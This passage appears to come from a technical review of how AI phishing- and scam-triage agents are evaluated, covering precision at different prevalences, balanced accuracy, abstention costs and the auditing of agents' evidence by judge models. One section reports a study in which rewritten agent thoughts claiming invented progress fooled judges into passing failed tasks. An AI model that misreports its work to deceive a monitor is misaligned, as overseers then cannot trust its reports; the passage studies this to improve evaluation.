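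Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong memory entries, using a setup similar to a frozen memory. They filled the memory with 100 cases whose verdicts they had checked by hand, then tested the agent on 500 other links. Recall was 0.91 with correct entries, 0.84 after they reversed a quarter of the stored verdicts, and 0.75 after they reversed half, so errors in memory clearly spread to new cases. The 0.91 figure needs checking, though, because all four scores for the correct memory match the agent's main SocPhish results to four decimal places, which is unlikely for a separate test on 500 links.

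They also tried a memory built from a database of known phishing sites. If a link's domain was in the database, the system flagged it at once. Otherwise, it compared the page's text with known phishing pages. Adding this memory raised recall from 0.64 to 0.79 but lowered the implied benign recall from 0.95 to 0.87, perhaps because many SocPhish links use shared platforms, where one phishing page can put a whole domain in the database. The paper doesn't say whether the database included any of the test links. An evaluator should remove exact matches from any such database before the test and never let the test's labels enter the agent's memory as feedback.

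## Scoring the verdict

An agent's accuracy depends partly on the mix of malicious and benign sites it is tested on. *CT0* (2026) describes a cybersecurity language model that had to give each of 1,000 emails a single phishing score and labelled every one safe. In a queue where one email in ten is malicious, that model would be 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on malicious emails and its recall on benign ones, would be 50%, no better than guessing.

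### From the test set to a real queue

TraceScope's published scores imply about 12 false alarms on 467 harmless sites, a false-positive rate of 2.6%, alongside its recall of 0.78. Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 links, 100 of them malicious. TraceScope would flag 78 of the malicious links and 23 of the 900 harmless ones, so 77% of its alarms would be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 links were malicious, it would flag about 8 of those and 25 harmless ones, and precision would fall to 23%. In general,

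precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where π is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate.

| Prevalence | TraceScope's precision | TraceScope's accuracy | Accuracy of clearing every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (the test set) | 0.94 | 91% | 66% |
| 10% | 0.77 | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.23 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 97% | 99.9% |

As phishing becomes rarer, TraceScope's accuracy rises while its alarms become less reliable. At 1% prevalence, a program that cleared every link would be more accurate than TraceScope but would catch no phishing. TraceScope's precision of 0.23 may still be acceptable, because a team checking 1,000 links could review only its 33 alarms and find about 8 of the 10 malicious links without opening the other 967.

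For emails that employees report, 10% is a reasonable upper guess for the share that are malicious. Microsoft, which sells its own triage agent, says that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organisations. The malicious share would be far lower for a filter that checks all incoming links.

These conversions assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in the new queue. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption when they project TraceScope's F1 to other prevalences. Dalton and colleagues measured the effect of prevalence by drawing test sets with different shares of phishing from one pool of pages. With recall held at 90%, the precision of their best detector was 0.97 at a prevalence of 24%, 0.86 at 5% and 0.54 at 1%. The formula predicts 0.55 at 1% from the 24% result, so it works well when only the share of phishing changes.

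The harmless sites also differ in practice. TraceScope's harmless test pages came from popular domains, whereas those in its pilot came from links that analysts had found suspicious. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged 2 of 25 harmless sites (8%), and its recall was 0.65. Those rates would give a precision of about 0.48 at 10% prevalence and 0.08 at 1%. With only two false alarms, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Even so, the 0.77 and 0.23 in the table are probably optimistic for a queue full of hard benign cases.

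### Flagging more sites or telling them apart

An agent can raise its recall just by flagging more sites. If it flagged 80% of all links at random, it would catch 80% of the malicious ones and clear 20% of the harmless ones. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, gives no credit for this:

J = recall + benign recall − 1.

The random agent's J is 0.80 + 0.20 − 1 = 0. Any system that always gives the same answer also has a J of 0. A perfect system has a J of 1, and a negative J means that the system flags a larger share of harmless sites than of malicious ones. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that J carries the same information as balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) / 2.

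J also measures how much the share of items a system flags changes with π, the malicious share of the queue. The flagged share is πR + (1 − π)F, which equals F + Jπ. TraceScope's J was 0.75 in its main test, so if the malicious share rose by 10 percentage points, the flagged share would rise by 7.5 points. With a J near zero, the flagged share would hardly change.

FraudSMSWalker's live test, with the addresses hidden, shows why this matters. Zhou and colleagues report the recalls and accuracies below, and J is calculated from the two recalls.

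| Agent | Fraud recall | Benign recall | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Always "benign"* | 0% | 100% | 0 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 84.0% | 21.0% | 0.05 | 50.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 89.8% | 13.1% | 0.03 | 49.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 90.1% | 17.3% | 0.07 | 49.4% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 79.2% | 19.6% | −0.01 | 47.9% |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 69.2% | 28.1% | −0.03 | 47.5% |
| *Always "fraud"* | 100% | 0% | 0 | 47.5% |
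| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.3% | 12.8% | −0.03 | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.4% | 30.0% | −0.05 | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64.2% | 30.3% | −0.06 | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 Thinking | 65.4% | 21.0% | −0.14 | 42.1% |

No agent was as accurate as always answering "benign". Fraud recall reached 90%, but benign recall never exceeded about 30%. Doubao, for example, caught 24 percentage points more of the frauds than GPT-5.5, but it also wrongly flagged 17 points more of the harmless cases. Most of its advantage in recall therefore came from flagging more cases overall, and the remaining 7 points could be chance.

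Kimi's lead in J depends on how the benchmark treats cases without a readable verdict. Kimi had 26 of these, which Zhou and colleagues count as errors in its accuracy but leave out of its recalls. The published percentages match 283 of 314 frauds caught and 62 of 359 harmless cases cleared. If the 26 also count as errors in the recalls, Kimi's fraud recall falls to 85%, its benign recall to 17%, and its J to 0.02, below Qwen's and Doubao's.

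Only Claude's J is clearly different from zero, and it is negative. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 57.9% accuracy, the best in the table. The agent must have been responding to a real difference between the scam and legitimate sites but taking it as evidence for the wrong verdict. Perhaps the legitimate sites still displayed working login and payment forms while some of the scams had gone offline or changed, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

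Zhou and colleagues conclude that showing Qwen3.6-Plus the address in the snapshot test mainly shifted the balance between fraud recall and benign recall. But J also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02 with the browser and from 0.12 to 0.04 with text, so the model probably became worse at telling fraudulent sites from benign ones too.

J is also limited because it can change when an agent becomes more or less willing to warn the user, even if the agent has learned nothing new. In ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues gave three of their agents the same errands with one added sentence, which warned that some websites may be scams. The share of scam episodes in which the agents stopped and warned the user rose by 25 percentage points, while completion of legitimate tasks fell by only 3 points. The models were the same, but they had warned too rarely under the original instructions. If an agent can report a probability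 instead of a yes or no, the evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing agents at the same recall, as Dalton and colleagues did.

J also gives recall and benign recall equal weight at every prevalence. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing models that grade other models, where this is an advantage. For triage it can hide a large difference in workload, as two systems in the *CT0* experiment show:

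| | Recall | False-positive rate | J | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CT0*, combined system | 92.6% | 6.8% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Simple check of domains and hosting | 83.8% | 0.2% | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The combined system has a slightly higher J. At 10% prevalence, it would raise about 7 more false alarms for each extra phishing email it caught, and at 1%, about 74. Which system is better depends on how much worse a missed phishing email is than a false alarm.

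It is therefore safest to report recall and benign recall separately, then precision at one or more stated prevalences. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes much the same for systems that detect impersonation in video and voice calls. It recommends reporting the share of attacks prevented alongside the share of legitimate calls that pass without interruption, because a system could prevent every attack by interrupting every call.

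### Runs that end without a verdict

An agent can also fail to answer, even on local sites like those in RiskChainBench. Liu and colleagues classify each run by the first stage at which it failed. An execution failure happens during the investigation, and a missing report means that the investigation ended without a usable verdict. The last column below shows accuracy among the runs that produced a usable verdict.

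| Model | Execution failure | Missing report | Wrong decision | Correct decision | Correct among runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 SOL | 20.0% | 1.3% | 15.8% | 62.8% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 57.3% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 1.2% | 16.2% | 55.2% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.8% | 10.2% | 14.3% | 53.7% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 33.0% | 2.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% | 80% |
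| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.5% | 36.7% | 9.0% | 49.8% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.0% | 1.3% | 7.2% | 47.5% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.2% | 1.0% | 10.3% | 41.5% | 80% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 57.7% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 29.5% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.8% | 21.0% | 9.8% | 26.3% | 73% |
| *All ten models* | *31.9%* | *8.2%* | *12.3%* | *47.5%* | *79%* |

Always answering "violation" is correct on 65.7% of runs and can't crash, because it doesn't use a browser. No model matched that accuracy over all runs, including GPT-5.6 SOL, the most accurate. The models fell short more because of failed runs than poor judgement, since every model was right on at least 73% of the runs in which it gave a verdict.

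The benchmark also uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels, so a system that never uses two of them scores badly. Always answering "violation" would score about 26%, while the ten models score between 36.5% and 59.3%.

Claude Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.6 SOL in accuracy by 13 points over all runs but leads it by about 5 among runs with a verdict, 85% to 80%. Accuracy over all runs is the better guide for a team that would use the agent exactly as tested and get nothing from a failed run. Accuracy among runs with a verdict measures how far to trust a verdict when the agent gives one. It would also matter to a developer who expected to fix the missing reports, for instance by retrying or passing the trace to another model.

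The second comparison doesn't prove that Opus has better judgement, because the two models finished different sites. Opus gave a verdict on about 353 of the 600 sites and GPT-5.6 SOL on about 472, and Opus may have finished more of the easy ones. A fair test of judgement would use only the sites on which both gave a verdict. Still, Opus would match GPT-5.6 SOL's overall score if it were right on only about 78 (32%) of the 247 runs where it gave no verdict.

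A default answer for failed runs would nearly eliminate the difference between the two systems. If both answered "violation" whenever a run failed, and the failed runs had the same mix of labels as the whole benchmark, both would score about 77%. Evaluators should therefore choose the default as carefully as they choose the model, and do so before the test.

### ScamWorld's much higher scores

When Wu and colleagues asked ScamWorld's agents directly whether a site was a scam, the agents did far better than FraudSMSWalker's. Across the six models, they identified 97% of the scams, and 95% of those that had deceived them during errands. The share of scams identified ranged from 88% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 100% for Qwen3.8 Flash, and the false alarm rate on the 53 legitimate sites ranged from 0% to 9%. J therefore ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, while the highest J in FraudSMSWalker's live test was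 0.07.

Many things differ between the two tests:

| | ScamWorld, asked directly | FraudSMSWalker, live pages | Evidence about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of fraud | A warning sign on every scam site, which the builders added to about half | Whatever the page shows that day | None |
| Harmless sites | Legitimate sites without the fake reviews and seals found on the scams | Many pages chosen from the same settings as the scams | Removing the fake signals cut detection during errands by 5 points, inconclusively |
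| Address | Visible | Hidden | Hiding it cut recognition by 4 points in ScamWorld |
| Page loading | Tested local pages | Some pages fail or have changed | Zhou and colleagues saw failed loads cause false alarms |
| Question | Is this website a scam? | Do the text message and the page together form a fraud? | None |
| Models | Newer, such as Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Older, such as Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | None |

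The largest gap is in false-alarm rates, which were at most 9% in ScamWorld and at least 70% in FraudSMSWalker. Hiding the address can't easily explain this gap, because the 4-point effect in ScamWorld applies only to recognizing scams, and Qwen raised fewer false alarms on FraudSMSWalker's snapshots when the address was hidden.

Failed page loads probably explain some of the false alarms, but not the whole gap in J. The local snapshots always loaded, and Qwen's J was still only 0.13. The snapshots are simplified, and the people who audited a sample of the cases had private notes that made the task easier. But they worked from similar evidence and nearly always agreed, so the cases seem to contain evidence that the model failed to weigh properly.

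The most likely remaining causes are the warning signs, the choice of harmless sites and the newer models. ScamWorld's legitimate sites also involve actions such as payments, so a payment form alone would not identify a scam, but the fake reviews and seals might. Running ScamWorld's six models on FraudSMSWalker's stored snapshots would show how much the models contribute.

Prevalence also matters, even with scores this high. If Qwen3.8 Flash kept its 100% recognition and 9% false alarms in a queue where 1% of sites were scams, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

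### The cost of an abstention

An unsure agent can refer a link to an analyst instead of guessing. RiskChainBench credits the answer "insufficient evidence" only on the 25 sites where people chose the same label, which tests whether an agent recognises the same gaps in the evidence as people do. On the other 575 sites, the benchmark scores a cautious referral no higher than a confident wrong verdict, although the two have very different consequences for a security team.

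A cost score can reflect those consequences:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm + referrals × cost of a review.

The cost of a review is the easiest to estimate, though estimates vary widely. Zhang and colleagues assume a two-minute review by an analyst paid $40 an hour, which costs $1.33. A post on Microsoft's community site says that reviewing a reported email often takes more than 25 minutes, which would cost about $16.67 at the same wage. That figure may be high because the post promotes an automated alternative. An email also takes longer to investigate than a single link.

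The next example uses invented results for 1,000 links, 100 of them malicious. A miss costs $100 on average, because many missed links never harm anyone, and a false alarm costs $50. The analysts make no mistakes.

| | Misses | False alarms | Referrals | Cost, 2-minute reviews | Cost, 25-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always decides | 22 | 23 | 0 | $3,350 | $3,350 |
| Agent that refers doubtful links | 10 | 10 | 150 | $1,700 | $4,000 |
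| Clear everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 900 | 0 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | $1,333 | $16,667 |

When a review takes two minutes, the cautious agent's cost is about half that of the agent that always decides, but the cost would be lower still if the team reviewed every link itself. The agent that always decides has the lowest cost when a review takes 25 minutes. Cost scores, just like accuracy, should be compared with baselines that give the same answer for every link, and "refer everything" is often the hardest of these to beat.

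If an agent gives a reliable probability p that a site is malicious, the same costs determine when it should abstain. Clearing the site has an expected cost of p × $100, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $50, and referring it costs the price of a review. With two-minute reviews, the agent should refer any site with a probability between about 1% and 97%. With 25-minute reviews, the range narrows to between 17% and 67%. If a review costs more than $33.33, or 50 minutes of the analyst's time, the agent should never refer a site.

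Failed runs belong in the calculation too, because an analyst has to handle those links. They may cost more than ordinary referrals, since a crashed run may leave little evidence for the analyst to start from. For the two models in RiskChainBench, suppose that each run without a verdict costs one review. Per 100 sites, Opus then costs 9.0 wrong verdicts and 41.2 reviews, compared with 15.8 wrong verdicts and 21.3 reviews for GPT-5.6 SOL. Opus is cheaper if

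(15.8 − 9.0) × cost of a wrong verdict > (41.2 − 21.3) × cost of a review,

that is, if a wrong verdict costs more than about 2.9 reviews. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 is cheaper than either from about 2.8 reviews upwards. This treats every wrong verdict alike, and some of the decisions counted as wrong may have been "insufficient evidence", which would also go to an analyst. A team with its own cost estimates should separate these outcomes before choosing a model.

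A trial with working analysts can measure the saving directly. Bono (2025), a Microsoft researcher, ran a randomised trial of the company's phishing triage agent on user-reported emails. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as the control group and spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Part of the benefit came from how the agent ordered the queue, which a score based only on its verdicts would leave out. True positives per minute does not count the malicious emails that analysts missed, so a team still needs to know the combined recall of the agent and its analysts.

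## Scoring the evidence behind the verdict

An agent can give the right verdict on a site without having seen anything that justifies it. Qwen3.6-Plus flagged about four in five of the live pages in FraudSMSWalker, and an agent that flags that many will be right about most scam sites whatever evidence it collects. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), an analysis of 10,734 traces from small language models, reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their correct outputs.

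Security teams need the evidence as well as the verdict, because they may have to justify blocking a business or asking a hosting company to remove a site. The evidence also helps show whether clicking was useful. If an agent flags the fake voicemail page but never taps the prompt, it can't have reached the verdict by interacting with the page.

An evidence auditor is a person or model that checks whether a verdict follows from the trace, without deciding the true label. The auditor's findings belong in a separate score because a careful investigation can still end in a wrong verdict.

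### Five checks on a trace

| Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do the cited items exist in the trace? | A program that looks up each cited step or file |
| Do they show what the agent claims? | Each claim and the item cited for it |
| Do they suffice for the verdict? | A standard for how much evidence a verdict requires |
| Was the search complete? | A list of the prompts, forms and links that a careful analyst would try |
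| Did the agent reach the decisive page before its verdict? | The decisive page, marked in advance, and the order of events |

A trace can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Zhang and colleagues require TraceScope's adjudicator to cite a stored item for every finding, but the adjudicator can still cite a real screenshot and describe it incorrectly.

An auditor comparing a claim with its source should have three possible answers. *ABF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace cryptocurrency payments, classifies claims as valid, invalid or indeterminate. A claim is indeterminate if a record is missing and nothing contradicts the claim. The same rule would suit failed page loads in triage, because a failed load isn't evidence of either fraud or honesty.

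Completeness matters most when an agent clears a site. One strong sign can justify a flag, but "no login form found" means little if the agent never tapped the prompt. *GroundEval* (2026) scores "verified absence", among other things, from traces, using fixed rules instead of a judge model. In triage, a similar rule could require the agent to tap the prompt before reporting that there is no form.

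Evaluators can also measure completeness by comparing an agent's findings with what people found. Kaur and colleagues had two coders investigate each site, then compared their findings with those in ReDence's report, including evidence that a site was legitimate. The reports contained 444 relevant findings that the coders had not recorded, and the coders could verify 428 of them (96%) from the material supplied. The coders had only two minutes per site, so the extra findings show that the reports add to a quick look but do not establish that the agent's search was complete.

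These two traces of the voicemail page are invented. In run A, the agent opens the page (step 1), scrolls down (step 2) and answers "phishing". It cites step 1 for its claim that the notice names no phone company, and step 2 for its claim that the page asks for a password. In run B, the agent taps the prompt, finds the login form, types a fake password and sees the browser send it to an unrelated address. It also answers "phishing", citing the notice, the form and the network request.

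| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Cited items that exist | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Claims that the cited items support | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sufficient evidence | No | Yes |
| Complete search | No, the prompt is untapped | Yes |
| Decisive page reached before the verdict | No | Yes |

Run A's claim about the password is true of the site, but the agent never saw the form and must have guessed. An auditor who knew the site might accept the claim because it is true, so the auditor should work only from the trace. The remaining claim, about an anonymous voicemail notice, is too weak to justify the verdict, yet both runs get the same score for accuracy.

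### Correct but unsupported verdicts in FraudSMSWalker

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to audit the nine agents' runs on live pages. This judge saw the agent's instructions, the trace and the final answer, but not the true label. A run passed only if it met all four conditions:

- The trace contained sufficient evidence.
- The conclusion matched that evidence.
- Any invented content stayed below a set level of severity.
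- The agent did not rely on the site's address or reputation, which the benchmark had hidden.

The agents' pass rates ranged from 9.6% to 32.2%, with GPT-5.5 the highest. Qwen3.6-Plus gave 356 correct verdicts out of 699, but the judge found support for only 56 of those and rejected the other 300. Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro gave 33 correct verdicts with support and 313 without.

Qwen's published recalls correspond to 279 frauds caught and 77 harmless cases cleared. Even if all 56 supported verdicts were on frauds, its verdicts on 223 of the 279 frauds it caught (80%) would still lack adequate support. Its 84% fraud recall is therefore poor evidence that it investigated those sites well.

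An evaluator can combine the two scores by crediting only verdicts that are both correct and supported. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on medical records, uses a similar measure called defect-free accuracy and reports how far it falls below ordinary accuracy. By this standard, Qwen's score would drop from 51% to 8%, and Doubao's from 50% to 5%.

The most common failure was a fraud verdict based on weak signs, such as an ordinary login form or a page that didn't load. In one published example, an agent gave a fraud verdict after seeing only a generic login page that matched the text message. In another, the agent saw several pages offering to turn medical insurance benefits into cash, which supported its fraud verdict.

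Many agents also called a site's domain unofficial or untrustworthy when they couldn't see its address. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 29% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and between 42% and 55% for most of the others. These claims had no basis in the traces, so the judge was right to reject them. In a deployment that shows the address, the same claims might be accurate and useful, so the support rates may differ.

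In the audit, the rate of unsupported fraud verdicts exceeded 63% for eight of the nine agents but was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 Thinking. Claude's recalls imply that it flagged about 507 cases, but only about 96 of its runs passed the audit, so at least 411 of its fraud verdicts must have failed. Zhou and colleagues explain that other conditions caught these failures. The zero still suggests that the judge labelled Claude's failures differently, so comparing agents on that label alone could be misleading.

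People also checked the judge. On 315 traces, human reviewers agreed with its pass or fail decision 91% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5,

which means that about half the traces in this sample passed, according to either the judge or the reviewers. In the benchmark itself, at most a third passed for any agent. Errors that matter little in a balanced sample can matter much more when passes are rare:

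true support rate = (measured rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate).

If the judge wrongly passes 9% of bad traces and wrongly fails 9% of good ones, the lowest measured pass rate, 9.6%, would correspond to a true rate of about 1%, and the highest, 32.2%, to about 28%. If every disagreement came from the judge rejecting a good trace, the true rates would be about 12% and 39%. Most verdicts lack support under either assumption, but the exact rates are uncertain.

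*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within authorised limits, drew half of a 100-trace audit sample from traces the judge had passed and half from traces it had failed, then weighted the results to match the proportions of passes and failures in the full set. Zhou and colleagues could do the same with their 315 traces.

### RiskChainBench's citation check and evidence score

Liu and colleagues divide the audit between a program and a model. The program checks that each citation in an agent's report leads to something the agent observed, and that the agent took only permitted actions. If a report fails these checks, the run counts as failed.

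This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it would accept run A because both cited steps exist. The program doesn't assess whether the content is suspicious.

For that, Liu and colleagues use a model that can interpret images. It reads the actions, screenshots, cited evidence, conclusion and stated reasons, but not the true label, the agent's identity, the site's address or the agent's hidden reasoning. It rates four qualities:

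- evidence faithfulness
- evidence sufficiency
- investigation completeness
- reasoning consistency

The evidence score is the plain average of the four ratings, so it can hide a serious failure in one of them. Suppose the agent taps the voicemail prompt several times, gets only an error, describes the error accurately and concludes that the site is phishing. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge might give it 1 for faithfulness, completeness and consistency but 0 for sufficiency. The average would be 0.75, although nothing in the trace justifies the verdict. Under FraudSMSWalker's rule, this run would fail, which is better for a team that has to act on the verdict. The separate ratings are more useful to a developer because they show what to fix.

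No human audit has yet validated these ratings. Liu and colleagues leave that to future work, and they don't use the evidence score to rank the models or decide whether a verdict is correct.

The score also covers only runs that the judge could rate. As with accuracy among runs that end in a verdict, an evaluator should compare two models only on sites where both have ratings, and publish the number of those sites.

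### Stopping before the decisive page

In 817 of the 1,700 ScamWorld episodes that ended in a warning (48%), the agent stopped before any of the decisive evidence was on screen. Wu and colleagues found that the share ranged from 34% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 62% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3.

In 927 of the 1,700 episodes, the agent gave its warning without navigating anywhere. A snapshot of the opening page might have been enough for many of these warnings, so a detector's ability to browse doesn't prove that browsing produced its verdicts. Stopping without navigating doesn't necessarily mean stopping too soon, since in at least 110 of these episodes the agent had already seen some of the decisive evidence.

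Whether an early stop is a fault depends on what the agent had seen by then. One ScamWorld site promises an 8,000% return after 450 days and shows a fake endorsement from Elon Musk. An agent given a one-sentence warning about scams stopped at its first step on this site and named both signs. No legitimate investment can promise such a return, so the agent didn't need to click further.

Another site sells an online course for what looks like a single payment, but the fine print points to terms that enrol every buyer in a membership costing $29 a month. One agent opened the terms, found the charge and stopped before paying. ScamWorld would also have counted a successful detection if the agent had stopped at the course page and called the site suspicious, with no evidence of the hidden subscription.

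Most of the warnings named a specific sign of fraud. When Wu and colleagues counted only those warnings, the models' detection rates ranged from 58% to 80%, compared with 65% to 81% under the main definition. Many of the early stops must therefore have been based on a specific sign, even if it wasn't the one the builders considered decisive.

The agents also rarely stopped without cause. They completed 94% to 100% of the errands on legitimate sites, so whatever prompted the early warnings was mostly absent there. But ScamWorld's legitimate sites have no fake reviews, so early signs like these may be much less reliable on the open web.

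An evaluator can test whether the agent had enough evidence for its verdicts by cutting each trace at the point where the agent stopped, then mixing these traces with equally short ones from hard benign cases. People then label the mixed set. If they can tell the two groups apart, the agent had enough evidence to stop. If they can't, its correct verdicts were partly luck, and it would probably raise false alarms on similar legitimate sites.

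Early clearances deserve more suspicion than early flags because an attacker can make any landing page look harmless. An agent that clears the voicemail page without tapping the prompt hasn't checked whether the prompt leads to something malicious. Even when the agent has enough evidence to flag a site, a team may want it to continue, because the address that receives the password is useful for blocking related sites. The agent's instructions should specify whether it must also find that address, so that the evaluator doesn't penalise it for stopping when it only had to reach a verdict.

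### How reliable automated auditors are

Models can audit far more traces than people can, but they also make mistakes. *AgentRewardBench* tested 12 model judges on a simpler question, whether a web agent had completed its task, and compared their answers with expert labels for 1,302 traces from five benchmarks. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so experts had labelled at least three in ten of the traces that each judge passed as failures. These judges used models such as GPT-4o and are now outdated.

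The human labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 traces that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful and rejected 8. The paper also reports that, in all three settings tested, judges agreed with people less on the quality of an agent's process than on its outcome. A model that checks outcomes well therefore can't be assumed to audit evidence well.

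Newer judges can agree closely with human labels when given enough help. In WebSP-Eval, Ramesh and colleagues found that a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 matched human labels on 95.5% of 200 traces. The judges received the full trace and a human-written list of the correct steps. The result is slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same traces to choose the three models. A triage evaluator could supply a similar list for each site ("tap the prompt, submit the form, check the destination"), as long as the judge also accepts other ways of reaching the evidence.

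Without such a list, judges overlook many faults. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that search for information and write reports. They planted a single fault, such as a misread search result, in a copy of a trace or report and asked judges to score both versions. Two annotators checked that only the altered copy contained the fault. A judge succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher.

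Among 14 judge models, the best success rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in using tools and 47.5% for faults in the final report. Giving both versions the same score counted as a failure, so a rate below 50% probably means that the judge often missed the fault, not that it did worse than guessing.

Judging one step or passage at a time worked much better than judging the whole trace or report. These are the success rates when judges used a list of scoring criteria:

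| | Whole trace or report | One step or passage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faults in reasoning | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4, faults in reports | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, faults in reasoning | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, faults in reports | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Some faults, such as an agent drifting away from the question, were easier to see in the full trace. A triage auditor should therefore compare each claim separately with its cited item, and read the full trace to decide whether the search was complete.

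An agent's written thoughts can mislead a judge, as AgentRewardBench's examples showed. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how often this happens by rewriting only the thoughts in 800 traces of web tasks, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one original trace, the agent chose 31 March as a check-in date when the user wanted 30 March, and the judge noticed the mistake. After the agent's thoughts were rewritten to claim that it had selected the right date, the judge marked the task as a success.

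Comments that described invented progress raised the rate of false successes by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Warning the judge not to trust the comments reduced the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. The fabrications were deliberate, so ordinary agents may mislead judges less often. Newer judges may also be less easily misled.

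Judges recognised fewer real successes when the agent's comments were removed altogether. For one model, o4-mini, recall fell by 13 points. An auditor also needs the agent's final explanation, since it contains the claims to check. One solution is for the auditor to describe the screenshots and network traffic before seeing any of the agent's comments, and then compare that description with the agent's claims.

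Wu and colleagues gave their judge a narrower job in ScamWorld. The judge decided whether the agent's final message contained a warning and checked any claims about completed actions against the site's log. Its kappa with human labels was 0.87 on 111 responses, and replacing it with any of three other models changed no agent's detection rate by more than 2.1 points. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistakes.

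Some disagreements reflect difficult cases more than poor judging. When ScopeBench compared its judge with five annotators, the judge agreed with them on 67 of the 68 traces where they were unanimous. Eight of its nine false alarms were on traces that one or two annotators had also flagged. Evaluators should therefore report results for clear and disputed traces separately.

A triage team can test its own auditor by planting faults, as in the REFLECT experiments. In run B, for example, the team could replace the screenshot of the login form with another copy of the voicemail notice. An auditor that still accepts the claim about the form hasn't checked the screenshot. The test also needs some unaltered traces, because an auditor that rejected everything would catch every planted fault.

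### Whether the evidence changed the verdict

Even a well-supported report may not show why the model reached its verdict. In run B, the model might have settled on "phishing" as soon as it saw the address, then collected the form and the network request to justify that answer.

In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) tested whether agents' success depends on the information in a source. They gave agents either a source with the correct answer to a question or a matching source with a wrong answer. In their basic setting, scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct version, so the agents' success depended on the answer itself and not just on having an extra source.

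An evaluator can use a stored trace to run a similar test for clicking. The evaluator removes the agent's comments and verdict from run B, then replays it to an adjudicator twice, once with all the pages and once without anything that appeared after the click. The click affected the verdict only if the adjudicator's two answers differ.

Removing pages also shortens the trace, which might affect the verdict by itself. A test closer to Luo and Peng's method would keep the form but change the password's recorded destination to the phone company's real address, along with any other details that show the site is fake. If the adjudicator still calls the site phishing, it isn't basing its verdict on where the password went, even if its report cites that.

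## Repeated runs, sample size and cost

When an evaluator removes a page from a trace and the adjudicator's verdict changes, the page may have mattered. The adjudicator may also just have answered differently the second time, as language models often do. A score for a whole test set can change for three reasons:

- Sites: another sample from the same queue would contain easier or harder sites.
- Runs: the same agent may tap the voicemail prompt today and overlook it tomorrow.
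- Visits: the site may have changed, gone offline or begun to block the agent.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population the benchmark represents. A developer who retests an agent on the same 600 sites after every update can ignore the uncertainty that comes from which sites were chosen, but a team choosing an agent for next month's links has to account for it because those links may lead to sites outside the benchmark.

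### What one run can and can't show

Liu and colleagues calculated RiskChainBench's intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 600 sites at random from the original 600, allowing repeats, and recalculated each model's score. They did this 2,000 times and took each model's interval from the spread of its scores.

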